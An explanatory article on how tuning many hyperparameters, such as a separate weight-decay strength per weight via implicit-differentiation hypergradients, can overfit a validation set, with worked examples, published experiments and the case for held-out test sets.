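# Overfitting a validation set by tuning many hyperparameters, and the need for held-out test sets

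## Weights, hyperparameters and the three data sets

In machine learning, a validation set is a collection of examples that developers keep out of a model's training and use to choose the model's settings, called hyperparameters. Developers usually tune only a few hyperparameters, and a good score on the validation set is then a fair guide to how the model will do on new data. When they tune a great many, they can overfit the validation set, which means choosing settings that suit its particular examples but make the model do much worse on other data. The usual protection is a third set of examples, the test set, which developers don't use to make any choices about the model.

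### What training does

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Logistic regression, one of the simplest image classifiers, computes a score for each possible label by multiplying every pixel by a weight and adding up the products, then turns the scores into probabilities. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and ten possible labels, so the classifier needs 7,840 weights, plus one constant per label. Large neural networks have millions or billions of weights.

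Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights and changes them step by step to improve the model's predictions on examples with known answers, the training set. "Improve" needs a measure, and the usual one is the loss. For a classifier, the loss on one example is typically minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. That comes to 0.1 if the model gave it 90 percent, 0.7 at 50 percent and 4.6 at 1 percent, so confident mistakes cost a lot. The training loss is the average over all n training examples:

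L_train(w) = (1/n) × [ℓ₁(w) + ℓ₂(w) + … + ℓₙ(w)]

Here w stands for all the weights and ℓᵢ(w) for the loss on example i. Gradient descent computes how steeply the average loss rises or falls with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats, often many thousands of times. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

Accuracy is the share of examples on which the model's top answer is right, and error is the share it gets wrong. People mostly report accuracy, but training minimizes the loss. A tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change any answers, so accuracy gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

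A model needs to predict well on new examples, since the answers to its training examples are already known. *Generalization*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calls the expected loss on new examples from the same source as the training data the generalisation error. No one can compute this error exactly, because that would take an endless supply of data. A model overfits when it fits its training data more closely than it fits the source of those data.

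The textbook Deep Learning with Python demonstrates an extreme case of overfitting by training a network on MNIST images whose labels have been shuffled, so that a picture of a 4 may carry the label 7. The training loss still goes down because the network memorises the shuffled labels, but accuracy on images outside the training set stays at 10 percent, which is what guessing among ten labels would give.

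A milder version can occur when the labels do depend on the inputs. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* sets up an artificial problem in which the answer is determined by 200 inputs plus random noise. It trains a linear model with 200 weights on only 300 examples. Because of the noise, even the true rule has an expected loss of 0.5, while a model that ignores the inputs and always predicts the same constant gets 1.5. After 50 passes through the data, the trained model's loss on its own examples had fallen to between 0.2 and 0.3. This is below the true rule's expected loss, so the model must have been fitting noise. On 1,000 examples outside the training set, its loss typically ended between 1.1 and 1.9, often no better than the constant prediction.

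A gap between a model's performance on training data and on fresh data isn't necessarily a fault. Dive into Deep Learning notes that the best deep networks often do far better on their training data than on held-out data.

### Weight decay, with one strength and with many

A common remedy for overfitting is weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Training then minimises the following sum in place of the plain loss:

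L_train(w) + (λ/2) × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

The model has d weights, and a single number λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is called weight decay because, at each step with learning rate η, gradient descent multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ), a number slightly below one, before making the usual gradient update. Weights therefore decay towards zero unless the gradient of the training loss keeps them away from it.

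To see why this helps, suppose a model predicts the temperature of a room from two thermometers that stand side by side. Weights of 1 and 1 make sense. Weights of 501 and −499 have the same sum, so they give almost the same predictions when the thermometers nearly agree, but they greatly magnify any difference between the readings. On a small training set, those differences may happen to match the noise in the answers. The squared weights add up to 2 for the first pair and 500,002 for the second, so even a very small λ rules out the second pair. In the problem with 200 weights, Dive into Deep Learning reports that a strength of 1/3 brought the final loss on the 1,000 outside examples down to between 0.75 and 1.05.

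The textbook calculated the 1/3 from the true sizes of the weights and the noise, which are known because the data are made up. In a real problem, nobody knows either. Choosing λ by the training loss would always give zero, because any penalty pulls the weights away from the point where that loss is lowest. Developers instead train the model several times with different penalty strengths λ, measure the loss of each trained model, without the penalty, on examples not used in training, and keep the strength that did best. Those examples are the validation set, and λ is a hyperparameter.

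Nothing in the formula requires a single strength. Each weight can have its own:

L_train(w) + (1/2) × (λ₁w₁² + λ₂w₂² + … + λ_d w_d²)

Weight j is fitted to the training data without a penalty when λ_j is zero, and a very high λ_j keeps it near zero, effectively removing it from the model. In the thermometer example, a high λ₁ and a zero λ₂ would produce a model that uses only the second instrument. Tuning a single λ on the validation set selects a model from a one-dimensional path of possible models, whereas tuning d strengths allows the selection to vary in as many as d directions, one for each weight.

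In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) tuned one hyperparameter for each of the 7,840 weights in a logistic regression model trained on MNIST. They report that typical applications at the time tuned fewer than 20 hyperparameters.

### A definition by role

The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) defines a hyperparameter as anything we can control in order to affect learning. In *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) describe hyperparameters as configuration variables that control how an algorithm behaves. Princeton University's course notes *Model Selection* call them "a (hopefully) small set of high-level parameters". The word "hopefully" matters because tuning many hyperparameters can overfit the validation set.

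For studying overfitting, it is useful to classify a model's numbers by the data that determine them. A weight is determined by the training set. A hyperparameter is held fixed while the weights train, and developers then choose its value by the result on the validation set. The same number can be either. A setting that someone copies from an old project and never revises is usually called a hyperparameter too, but no validation data went into choosing it, so it cannot have overfitted them.

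Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, trained an image classifier together with a second, smaller network that altered the training images before they reached the classifier. The second network had 6,659 ordinary weights, but they count as hyperparameters because the validation loss determined them. In another experiment, the researchers treated pixels as hyperparameters. They built tiny artificial training sets, with one image per label, and adjusted every pixel until a model trained on those images did well on the validation data.

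Hyperparameters can also be fit to the training set. Maclaurin and colleagues tuned 800 separate learning rates for a small network on the training error, to avoid a side effect of such schedules. Learning rates are the standard example of a hyperparameter, but tuning these did not use the validation set, so for present purposes they belong with the weights.

The same paper takes this idea to its limit by treating the starting values of the weights in gradient descent as hyperparameters too. If all the learning rates are then set to zero, the weights never change from their starting values, the training set has no effect, and tuning the hyperparameters on the validation set becomes ordinary training on the validation set. The three researchers declined to try this, citing "philosophical vertigo", but the limiting case shows that tuning and training are the same kind of operation performed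 on different data. Deep Learning with Python likewise calls tuning "a form of learning". Anything that can go wrong with the training set can therefore, in principle, go wrong with the validation set.

### Why three sets

Suppose twenty classifiers answer yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, so each has a true accuracy of 50 percent. If they are all tested on the same 50 examples, each will get 25 right on average, give or take three or four. But the best of the twenty will get between 31 and 32 right on average, or about 63 percent, and the chance that at least one of them reaches 60 percent is about 88 percent. Someone who saw only the best score would conclude that the classifier had learned something, but on 50 new examples it would get 25 right on average.

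Statisticians know the effect from multiple testing. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates it with a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until one passes the usual significance threshold.

It's worth being exact about what went wrong, because no single score was at fault. Take a model that somebody settled on before looking at the 50 examples. Its expected loss on each example equals its generalisation error, so its average loss over all 50 has that same expected value. The score is noisy but unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, with no lean in either direction. This holds for each of the twenty coin-flippers separately. It fails for the winner, because the examples helped decide which one the winner would be. For K candidates with validation losses V₁ to V_K, and E for the average over all the validation sets one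 might have drawn:

E[ min(V₁, …, V_K) ] ≤ min( E[V₁], …, E[V_K] )

The lowest loss in any draw is no higher than the loss of the truly best candidate in that draw, so the same holds on average, and the average is strictly lower unless one candidate comes first in every possible draw. On average, then, the winner's validation loss is lower than its true expected loss, though in a single draw it can be higher. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) accordingly describes the validation error of a selected configuration as a biased estimate, and notes that a further held-out test set gives an unbiased one. In the coin example only the score was misleading, since all twenty candidates were equally useless. When candidates differ in quality, a search can also select a luckier model over a better one.

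Developers therefore use three data sets. They use the training set to fit the weights, the validation set to choose the hyperparameters, and the test set to measure the final model once, after every choice has been made. Many developers retrain the chosen configuration on the combined training and validation data before that final measurement. The test score is unbiased because it played no part in choosing the model, provided that the test examples come from the same source as the data the model will be used on later. The score is still noisy. For a model that is right about half the time, the typical error is 7 percentage points with 50 test examples and half a point with 10,000.

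If a developer looks at the test score, changes the model in response and tests again, the test set has become a validation set, even if it is still called a test set. Dive into Deep Learning asks, "But if we overfit the test data, how would we ever know?" and acknowledges that the accuracies in its own experiments are really validation accuracies.

The amount of bias depends on how much information the search can extract from the validation examples. Deep Learning with Python describes this as information leaking into the model, a few bits for a single adjustment and more with every round of tuning. In the coin example, naming one candidate out of twenty takes fewer than five bits. The correct labels of 50 images with ten possible classes hold about 166 bits, so a choice among twenty models can encode only a small fraction of that information. With a separate weight decay for each of 7,840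 weights, the settings could encode those labels 47 times over, even if each weight decay could only be on or off. This capacity does not prove that a search will memorise the labels, but Lorraine and colleagues found settings that reached 100 percent accuracy on a validation set of 50 images, with far lower test accuracy.

If we use the validation set to choose as many hyperparameters as there are weights fitted to the training set, a good validation score may no longer predict how the model will do on new data. To estimate that, we need a test set that we haven't used to choose either the weights or the hyperparameters.

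## How gradient descent can tune millions of hyperparameters

A penalty can easily include a separate decay strength for every weight, but finding good values for thousands or millions of strengths is harder. The methods developers use to tune a handful of settings would need far too many training runs. Gradient descent can tune all the strengths if a program can compute how the validation loss changes with each one.

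### The limits of trial and error

Most tuning methods treat training as a black box. They pick a configuration (one value for every hyperparameter), train the model, measure the validation loss and try again. Grid search tries every combination of a few values per hyperparameter. With five values each, three hyperparameters take 125 training runs and ten take nearly ten million, and *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) notes that this growth is exponential. For the 7,840 decay strengths of the MNIST classifier, a grid with only two values per strength would require a number of runs that is 2,361 digits long.

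Random search draws configurations at random and does well when only a few of the hyperparameters matter. Franceschi and colleagues show how the number of draws it needs grows with the number of hyperparameters that matter. Suppose that m hyperparameters matter and that a good result needs each of them to fall in the right half of its range. A single draw then succeeds with probability 1 in 2^m. For a 95 percent chance of at least one success, random search needs 23 draws when m is 3, about 3,070 when m is 10, and about 3.1 million when m is 20.

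Bayesian optimisation chooses each new trial by fitting a fast statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the validation losses measured so far. The model predicts the loss of untried configurations and how uncertain each prediction is, and the method then tries the most promising configuration. In 2015 Maclaurin and colleagues put the limit for such methods at 10 to 20 hyperparameters, and Lorraine and colleagues later wrote that Bayesian optimisation often breaks down above 100.

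Those ceilings are out of date. In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) changed one default assumption so that the statistical model expects a smoother loss when there are more dimensions. Standard Bayesian optimization then beat specialised methods on several realistic problems. In *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) ran six leading methods on problems with 60 to 6,392 dimensions, mostly for 1,000 trials each. They found no compelling evidence that more complex statistical models beat a well-implemented Gaussian process.

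Bayesian optimisation can therefore find better configurations in thousands of dimensions, but it can't learn what each hyperparameter does. A training run returns one number, the validation loss. With D hyperparameters, even a straight-line approximation around one configuration needs D + 1 numbers, the loss there and a slope for each hyperparameter. Doumont, Fan and colleagues point out in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) that a budget of about D runs is too small even for that. Lorraine and colleagues tuned more than 50 million decay strengths for AlexNet, an image classifier, so the approximation would take more than 50 million training runs.

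Maclaurin and colleagues observe that, with gradients, the information from each training run grows with the number of hyperparameters, because one run yields a slope for each of them.

### One optimisation inside another

Tuning is a bilevel problem, in which every step of an outer search depends on the solution of an inner one. The inner problem is ordinary training with a fixed list of strengths λ = (λ₁, …, λ_d). Write J(λ, w) for the penalised training loss, L_train(w) + (1/2) × (λ₁w₁² + … + λ_d w_d²). Training looks for the weights that minimise J. Since the answer depends on the strengths, write it as w*(λ). Lorraine and colleagues call this the best response of the weights to the hyperparameters. The outer problem is to choose the strengths that make the validation loss of those trained weights as low as possible:

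choose λ to minimise L_val(w*(λ)), where w*(λ) minimises J(λ, w)

Developers measure the validation loss without the penalty, so the strengths affect it only by changing the weights that training produces. If a program holds those weights fixed and differentiates the validation loss with respect to a strength, it gets zero. The gradient comes entirely from how the trained weights change when the strengths change.

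### Deriving the hypergradient

The hypergradient is the list of slopes of the validation loss with respect to each hyperparameter, taken through the trained weights. By the chain rule, the slope for strength k is a sum over all the weights:

∂L_val/∂λ_k = Σ_j (∂L_val/∂w_j) × (∂w*_j/∂λ_k)

The first factor is an ordinary gradient on the validation set, which any machine-learning library can compute. The second is how much trained weight j changes when strength k rises slightly. Raising λ_k a little and retraining would measure it, but that would require an extra training run for every hyperparameter.

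The implicit function theorem gives the same quantity without retraining. At the end of successful training, J has no slope in any weight:

∂J/∂w = 0 at w = w*(λ)

This equation holds for the current strengths and also for nearby ones, since each nearby λ has its own trained weights with zero slope. The left-hand side therefore stays at zero as λ changes, so its derivative with respect to λ is zero too. Changing λ affects the slope in two ways: directly, because the penalty changes, and indirectly, because the weights move. The two effects must cancel:

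M + H × (∂w*/∂λ) = 0

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J with respect to every pair of weights, which describes how the training loss curves. M is the table of mixed second derivatives, which gives the change in the slope for each weight when each hyperparameter changes and the weights stay put. Solving for the unknown gives

∂w*/∂λ = −H⁻¹M

and putting this into the chain rule gives the hypergradient:

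∂L_val/∂λ = −(∂L_val/∂w) × H⁻¹ × M

If H has an inverse, the theorem guarantees that w*(λ) exists as a smooth function near the current strengths, so it can be differentiated there.

When each weight has its own decay strength, M is diagonal. The slope of J for weight j contains the term λ_j w_j, so its derivative with respect to λ_j is w_j, and its derivative with respect to every other strength is zero. For a model with a single weight w and curvature h, the formula reduces to ∂w*/∂λ = −w/h. Raising the strength moves the weight towards zero, and moves it less where the training loss curves steeply.

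### Avoiding the inverse

H has a row and a column for every weight. For the MNIST classifier that makes 61 million entries. For a model with 50 million weights it makes 2.5 × 10¹⁵, about 10 petabytes at four bytes each, and inverting a general matrix takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of its width. Lorraine and colleagues never build H. They approximate the effect of its inverse with a Neumann series, the matrix version of a formula for ordinary numbers:

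1/h = α × [1 + (1 − αh) + (1 − αh)² + (1 − αh)³ + …]

This is true whenever αh lies between 0 and 2. If h is 4 and α is 0.2, the first three terms give 0.2 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.04) = 0.248, close to the true 0.25. For matrices, with I as the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, the formula becomes

H⁻¹ = α × [I + (I − αH) + (I − αH)² + …]

and it holds if every curvature of J lies between 0 and 2/α. The researchers use the learning rate of the weights for α. The α in front only rescales the hypergradient, so a program can leave it out and adjust the step size of the hyperparameters.

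A program computes only the first few terms of the series, and the resulting error depends on the curvature. If h is 0.01 instead of 4, three terms give about 0.6, but the true inverse is 100. In a flat direction like this one, the trained weights would eventually move a long way, and three terms account for only the start of that movement. Lorraine and colleagues prove that, starting from fully trained weights, a Neumann series of i terms gives exactly the same answer as taking i more steps of gradient descent and differentiating through them.

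The calculation only ever needs H multiplied by a vector. Automatic differentiation supplies that product directly, at a cost similar to that of an ordinary gradient. The full algorithm goes round a loop:

1. Take a number of ordinary gradient steps on the weights, with the strengths fixed.
2. Compute the gradient v of the validation loss with respect to the weights, and start a running total p equal to v.
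3. Replace v by v − αHv and add the new v to p. Repeat this a few times.
4. Multiply p by −αM to get the hypergradient. For per-weight decay, the slope for strength j is simply −α p_j w_j.
5. Move each strength a small step in the direction that lowers the validation loss, and return to the start without resetting the weights.

A small change in the strengths changes the best response only slightly, so the algorithm can continue from the current weights. The model therefore trains once, and its hyperparameters change during training. According to Lorraine and colleagues, this takes a few times as much compute as standard training.

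They also checked the Neumann series approximation on a linear model of house prices, small enough to calculate the exact hypergradient. They compared it with conjugate gradient, a standard step-by-step method for solving linear equations. The Neumann series often gave a more accurate direction, but the conjugate gradient estimate was always closer to the exact hypergradient in straight-line distance.

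### Unrolling the training run, or skipping the Hessian

Maclaurin and colleagues had tuned thousands of hyperparameters with a different method, called unrolled differentiation. Training by gradient descent is a chain of steps, each of which slightly changes the weights. Backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients in a neural network, can run backward through the whole chain, from the validation loss to the first training step, and compute how every hyperparameter affects that loss. The method works even if training has not converged, and it can tune learning rates and starting weights because both affect the training steps.

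The difficulty is memory, because the backward pass needs the weights from every training step. If the weights take up one gigabyte and training takes 10,000 steps, storing them all takes ten terabytes. A common solution, checkpointing, stores the weights from only some steps and recomputes the rest. Franceschi and colleagues explain that with the best spacing between checkpoints, memory grows with the square root of the number of steps and computation roughly doubles.

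Maclaurin and colleagues instead ran training in reverse to reconstruct the earlier weights. They used gradient descent with momentum, in which each step keeps a fraction of the previous step's velocity. A program can undo every step in exact arithmetic, but on a real computer, multiplying the velocity by 0.9 loses some of its last digits, and the errors grow exponentially as training runs backward. The researchers therefore stored just the lost digits, which took an average of a fraction of a bit per number per step. This cut the memory by a factor of 200 for a momentum of 0.9.

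Unrolling also works poorly when the learning rate is high, because training becomes chaotic and the hypergradient no longer indicates what a small change in a hyperparameter would do. To avoid this, Maclaurin and colleagues began with small learning rates and stopped tuning when the hypergradients started to grow. Unrolled differentiation can overfit the validation set too, a problem that *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) analyses.

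A much cruder shortcut is to replace H⁻¹ with the identity matrix, which keeps only the first term of the Neumann series. Luketina, Berglund and colleagues (2015) did this in *Scalable Gradient-Based Tuning of Continuous Regularization Hyperparameters*, considering only a hyperparameter's effect on the latest weight update. For per-weight decay, the slope for strength j is then proportional to −w_j × ∂L_val/∂w_j, which takes almost no computation. For other hyperparameters, such as the amount of random noise added to a network's inner layers, finding the slope took about three times as much computation as backpropagation. They reduced this to about 30 percent extra by updating the hyperparameters once every ten weight updates. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee convergence.

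The table gives rough memory needs for a model with one gigabyte of weights, 10,000 training steps and one decay strength per weight.

| Method | Memory grows with | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling, every step stored | weights × steps | 10 terabytes |
| Unrolling with checkpoints | weights × square root of steps | 100 gigabytes |
| Reversed training with momentum 0.9, Maclaurin and colleagues | weights × steps, at 1/200 of the size | 50 gigabytes |
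| Neumann series, Lorraine and colleagues | weights + hyperparameters | a few gigabytes |
| Identity matrix, Luketina and colleagues | weights + hyperparameters | a few gigabytes |

### What per-weight strengths can reach

These methods make it affordable to tune as many hyperparameters as there are weights. How much freedom this gives the validation set follows from the condition that training has to satisfy. At trained weights, J has zero slope in each weight, so for weight j

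λ_j × w_j = −∂L_train/∂w_j

Training solves this equation for the weights when the strengths are given, but one can also solve it the other way round. Pick any list of weights w, compute the gradient of the plain training loss at that point, and set

λ_j = −(∂L_train/∂w_j) / w_j

With these strengths, the chosen weights satisfy the condition for a trained model. A decay strength can't be negative, so this works only if the training loss pushes each weight away from zero (the weight and its gradient have opposite signs) or the gradient is zero. Apart from this restriction, almost any list of weights is reachable, so choosing the strengths is close to choosing the weights themselves.

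The training set can still prevent a weight from changing sign or growing beyond a certain size. If a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, the training loss doesn't depend on that pixel's weights, so any positive strength takes them to zero whatever the validation images look like. The recipe works most cleanly for models such as logistic regression, whose training loss has a single valley. In a deep network, the chosen weights might be a point of zero slope that isn't a minimum, or a minimum that training never reaches from its starting point.

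The hypergradient leads to the same conclusion. Let q be H⁻¹ times the gradient of the validation loss in the weights. The slope of the validation loss with respect to strength j is −q_j w_j. If no weight is zero and no strength has hit its lower limit of zero, these slopes are all zero only when every q_j is zero, which requires the gradient in the weights to be zero too. Training directly on the validation set would also stop at such a point. With one shared strength, tuning stops as soon as the sum q₁w₁ + … + q_d w_d is zero, and the validation loss can still slope steeply in individual weights.

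### An example with three weights

For example, suppose a model has three weights, and each loss is half the sum of squared differences between those weights and some ideal weights. The ideal is (2, −1, 1) for the training set, (1, −1, 0.25) for the validation set and (1.2, −0.6, 0.6) for new data. The ideal for new data stands for the truth, and the other two differ from it because each set is a limited sample with its own noise.

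Training with penalty strength λ_j turns an ideal training weight a_j into a_j / (1 + λ_j). With no penalty, the trained weights are (2, −1, 1), the validation loss is 0.781, and the loss on new data is 0.48.

With one strength per weight, the hypergradient at zero strength is (−2, 0, −0.75), so gradient descent raises the first and third strengths and leaves the second alone. A step of size 0.1 takes the strengths to (0.2, 0, 0.075) and the validation loss to 0.45. If the search continues in small steps, it reaches strengths (1, 0, 3), which give the weights (1, −1, 0.25). These match the validation ideal, so the validation loss is 0. Along the way, the loss on new data falls to about 0.08, when the first and third weights are close to 1.2 and 0.6, and then rises to 0.161 while the validation loss is still falling.

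The recipe for choosing strengths gives the same result without a search. At the weights (1, −1, 0.25), the gradient of the training loss is (−1, 0, −0.75). Dividing each component by the corresponding weight and changing the sign gives the strengths (1, 0, 3).

With one shared strength, the trained weights are always a scaled-down copy of (2, −1, 1). A strength of about 0.85 gives the lowest validation loss, with weights of roughly (1.08, −0.54, 0.54).

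| | Strengths | Validation loss | Loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0, 0, 0 | 0.781 | 0.480 |
| One shared strength | 0.85 for all | 0.151 | 0.010 |
| One strength per weight | 1, 0, 3 | 0 | 0.161 |

Per-weight tuning has the best validation score but does about sixteen times worse on new data than the shared strength. It still beats having no penalty, so a developer who compared it only with the untuned model would count it as a success.

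This example favours the shared strength because the ideal for new data is exactly 0.6 times the training ideal, so it lies on the path that a single strength can follow. If the truth had been near (1, −1, 0.25), the extra freedom would have helped. The validation loss is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Lorraine and colleagues produced the same pattern with real image and text models, including AlexNet with 50 million strengths.

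### Where the method does not apply

The derivation through the implicit function theorem covers hyperparameters that appear in the training loss, such as decay strengths. A learning rate doesn't appear in the training loss. It changes the path training takes towards the minimum but doesn't move the minimum, so M and the hypergradient are both zero. In practice, training stops after a finite number of steps, and the weights at that point do depend on the learning rate.

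*Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato, 2021) closed this gap by applying the same reasoning to the weight-update formula instead of the slope of the loss. Learning rates and momentum appear in that formula, so the method can tune them, even with a separate learning rate for each weight. Memory use still grows only with the number of weights plus hyperparameters, and training takes two to three times as long as usual.

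Discrete choices, such as the number of layers in a network, have no slope because they can't change by tiny amounts. Sometimes a developer can tune a continuous quantity instead. For example, Franceschi and colleagues describe replacing a yes-or-no setting with the probability of a yes, which gradient descent can tune. Not every choice has such a substitute. Even when one exists, gradient descent follows the slope from its starting point and may settle in a poor local minimum that a broader search would have avoided.

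The theorem also assumes that training has reached a point of zero slope and that H has an inverse. Large networks often stop well short of such a point, and many have directions in which the loss is flat, so H has no inverse. A positive decay strength helps with the second problem by adding curvature along the weight it applies to. When these assumptions fail, the formula only approximates the hypergradient. Clarke and colleagues expect the approximation to be inaccurate early in training and to improve as the weights settle, which is one reason to take several weight steps before each hyperparameter update.

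Better approximations of the hypergradient don't remove the risk of overfitting. *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Zhou, Shu and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a computed hypergradient into bias and variance. Bias comes from shortcuts in the calculation, such as unfinished training or a truncated series, and most earlier theory dealt with it. Variance comes from which examples happened to land in the training and validation sets, and the paper links it to overfitting the validation set. In the three-weight example, every formula is exact, so the hypergradient has no bias, but the search still ends at weights that suit only the validation set.

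## Experiments with perfect validation accuracy and low test accuracy

Researchers have matched the three-weight example's perfect validation score with standard image classifiers and a language model, even though training and hypergradients are only approximate in real networks. They did this by tuning a separate decay strength for each weight on a very small validation set. It is harder to tell how much the tuning hurt accuracy on new data, because a model with so few training examples does badly there even without tuning.

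### Fifty images for training and fifty for tuning

Lorraine and colleagues drew 50 training images and 50 validation images from MNIST, and did the same with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. To measure the result they used the standard test set of each collection, which holds 10,000 images. They trained five classifiers on each set of 50 images and tuned a separate decay strength for every weight:

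- logistic regression
- a network with one hidden layer as wide as its input, which means 784 units for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10
- LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s
- AlexNet, a far larger network from 2012
- ResNet44, a 44-layer network of a later design

For AlexNet this came to more than 50 million strengths, about a million for every validation image.

All ten combinations of model and data ended with 100 percent accuracy on both the training and validation images, but their test accuracy was much lower. The researchers show the test results only as curves, without exact numbers.

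For a classifier chosen beforehand, a perfect score on 50 random images would be strong evidence of a true accuracy above 94 percent, because a classifier with 94 percent accuracy would get all 50 right only about once in twenty tries. In the AlexNet experiment, the same images had already been used to choose 50 million settings, so the perfect score is almost no evidence of how the model will do on other images.

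The researchers ran a similar test on text with an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time, keeps a running memory of earlier words and predicts the next word. It had 13,280,400 weights, each with its own decay strength. The data were 10 training sequences and 10 validation sequences from the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of newspaper text. The validation loss fell almost to zero, which means the network gave each correct next word a probability of nearly 100 percent.

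No model can predict fresh newspaper text with near-zero loss. When the same researchers trained an LSTM of this kind on the whole corpus and tuned it carefully, its test loss was about 4.2, meaning it gave a typical next word a probability of about 1.5 percent. The near-zero loss is therefore a sign of overfitting, even without a test result.

Lorraine and colleagues ran these experiments to check their optimiser, not to measure how much harm the tuning does. They present the perfect validation scores as proof of the algorithm's power, because it must compute useful hypergradients to drive the validation error to zero with millions of hyperparameters.

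### Separating the effect of tuning from the effect of scarce data

Fifty training images are about five per label. A classifier trained on so few does badly on new images with or without tuning, so the low test accuracy could come from the small training set, the tuning, or both. Varying only the amount of tuning, with the same model and training images, would distinguish these explanations.

A perfect validation score is not harmful in itself, either. AlexNet trained in the ordinary way on all 100 images would probably label all of them correctly and do a little better on the test set than the same network trained on 50. Tuning decay strengths, however, can only hold back weights that the network would learn from the training images, as the reachability argument showed. The search therefore fits the validation labels by weakening or removing weights, including some that would have been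 useful on other images.

Cherian, Taube and colleagues (2020) made the missing comparison in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization By Way Of PAC-Bayes Bound Minimization*. They repeated the experiment with 50 training and 50 validation images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, again with one regularization strength per weight. They tested a linear classifier and two deeper networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. ResNet-18 alone needed more than 12 million strengths. They updated the strengths after every 1,000 training steps on the weights, and ran every combination five times from different random starting weights.

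All the tuned models reached a validation loss near zero and labelled at least 98 percent of the validation images (49 out of 50) correctly, but their test accuracy dropped substantially as the tuning went on. The training images and the network stayed the same throughout, so the drop was caused by the tuning and not by a shortage of training data.

Lorraine and colleagues approximated the inverse Hessian in the hypergradient with a Neumann series. Cherian and colleagues instead replaced it with the identity matrix, a shortcut from Luketina and colleagues. Both groups overfitted the validation set, so even a rough hypergradient can be enough to overfit it.

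### A penalty for disagreement between the two data sets

Cherian and colleagues also proposed a remedy. In their version, the search no longer minimises the validation loss alone. It minimises

L_val + ζ × √( ‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² + … + ‖g_T‖² )

Here g_t is the gradient of the training loss minus the gradient of the validation loss, both taken with respect to the weights at training step t. The squared norm ‖g_t‖² is the sum of the squared entries of g_t, and the number ζ sets the strength of the penalty.

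The penalty is small if the training and validation gradients point in similar directions throughout training. A real pattern in the data, such as the shape of a handwritten 4, should produce similar gradients on both sets. Strengths that exploit the peculiarities of 50 validation images tend to make the two gradients disagree, which raises the penalty.

With the penalty, test accuracy was higher and stayed stable as tuning continued. The researchers compared the penalty with a simple selection rule for the unpenalised search, which picks the model with the smallest weights among all those visited that had the highest validation accuracy. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 10.

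| Model | Data | Smallest-weights rule | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | MNIST | 56.8 | 64.0 |
| Linear classifier | CIFAR-10 | 16.2 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-18 | MNIST | 63.3 | 71.9 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| ResNet-34 | MNIST | 52.5 | 58.6 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 14.4 | 16.1 |

The models in the column for the selection rule had the best validation accuracy in their search, at least 98 percent, but scored between 14.4 and 63.3 percent on the test set. The gap between validation and test accuracy is at least 34 percentage points for ResNet-18 on MNIST and at least 83 for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. Much of the gap comes from the small training set, since the penalised models also scored below 20 percent on CIFAR-10.

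Cherian and colleagues describe the benefit of the penalty as a 12 percent improvement, but this is a relative figure. Average accuracy over the six combinations rose by about five points, from 36.7 to 41.6 percent. The table compares the penalty with a simple rule and has no column for a network without tuning, so the evidence that tuning did harm is in the curves of test accuracy.

They chose ζ by trying a grid of values and keeping the one with the lowest error on data outside the training and validation sets. This tunes a hyperparameter on data that should only be used to measure the result, so the figures in the penalty column are slightly too favorable. The bias is probably minor, because ζ is a single number and a wide range of values gave a lower test loss than no penalty.

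The experiments support the penalty better than the theory does. The researchers derived the penalty from an upper bound on the error on new data, but a constant in the bound is so large that, as they acknowledge, the bound currently guarantees nothing. They rely instead on their observation that, when they varied ζ, searches that ended with a smaller penalty term also ended with a smaller gap between test loss and validation loss.

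### Overfitting when the right answer is known

The same paper has an experiment in which the training set can't explain the overfitting. The researchers generated 500 examples, each with 500 random inputs and a random label unrelated to them, and used half the examples for training and half for validation. No model can predict such labels better than chance, so any apparent success is overfitting. The statistician David Freedman described a version of this problem in 1983, and it is now called Freedman's paradox.

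The search started with an empty linear model and added inputs one at a time, always choosing the input that most reduced the validation error. Whether to include each input is a yes-or-no hyperparameter, so the search did not use gradients with respect to hyperparameters. As the model grew, validation error went down and test error went up, so the model with the best validation score was one of the worst on the test set.

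In a second version, two of the 500 inputs did help predict the label. Selection by validation error alone still added useless inputs. With the gradient penalty, the best-scoring model contained only the two real inputs. The Akaike Information Criterion, which adds a fixed penalty for each input in the model, also identified the correct model. It works only when the hyperparameters control how many inputs the model has, so it doesn't help with 12 million decay strengths.

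### Weights that carry traces of earlier settings

Neither research group reset the weights after changing the strengths. Cherian and colleagues also tried the slower alternative of resetting the weights to the same starting point before every update of the strengths. The overfitting disappeared for some combinations of model and data and shrank for the others. The gradient penalty still improved test accuracy, but by less. They report these results in words, without figures.

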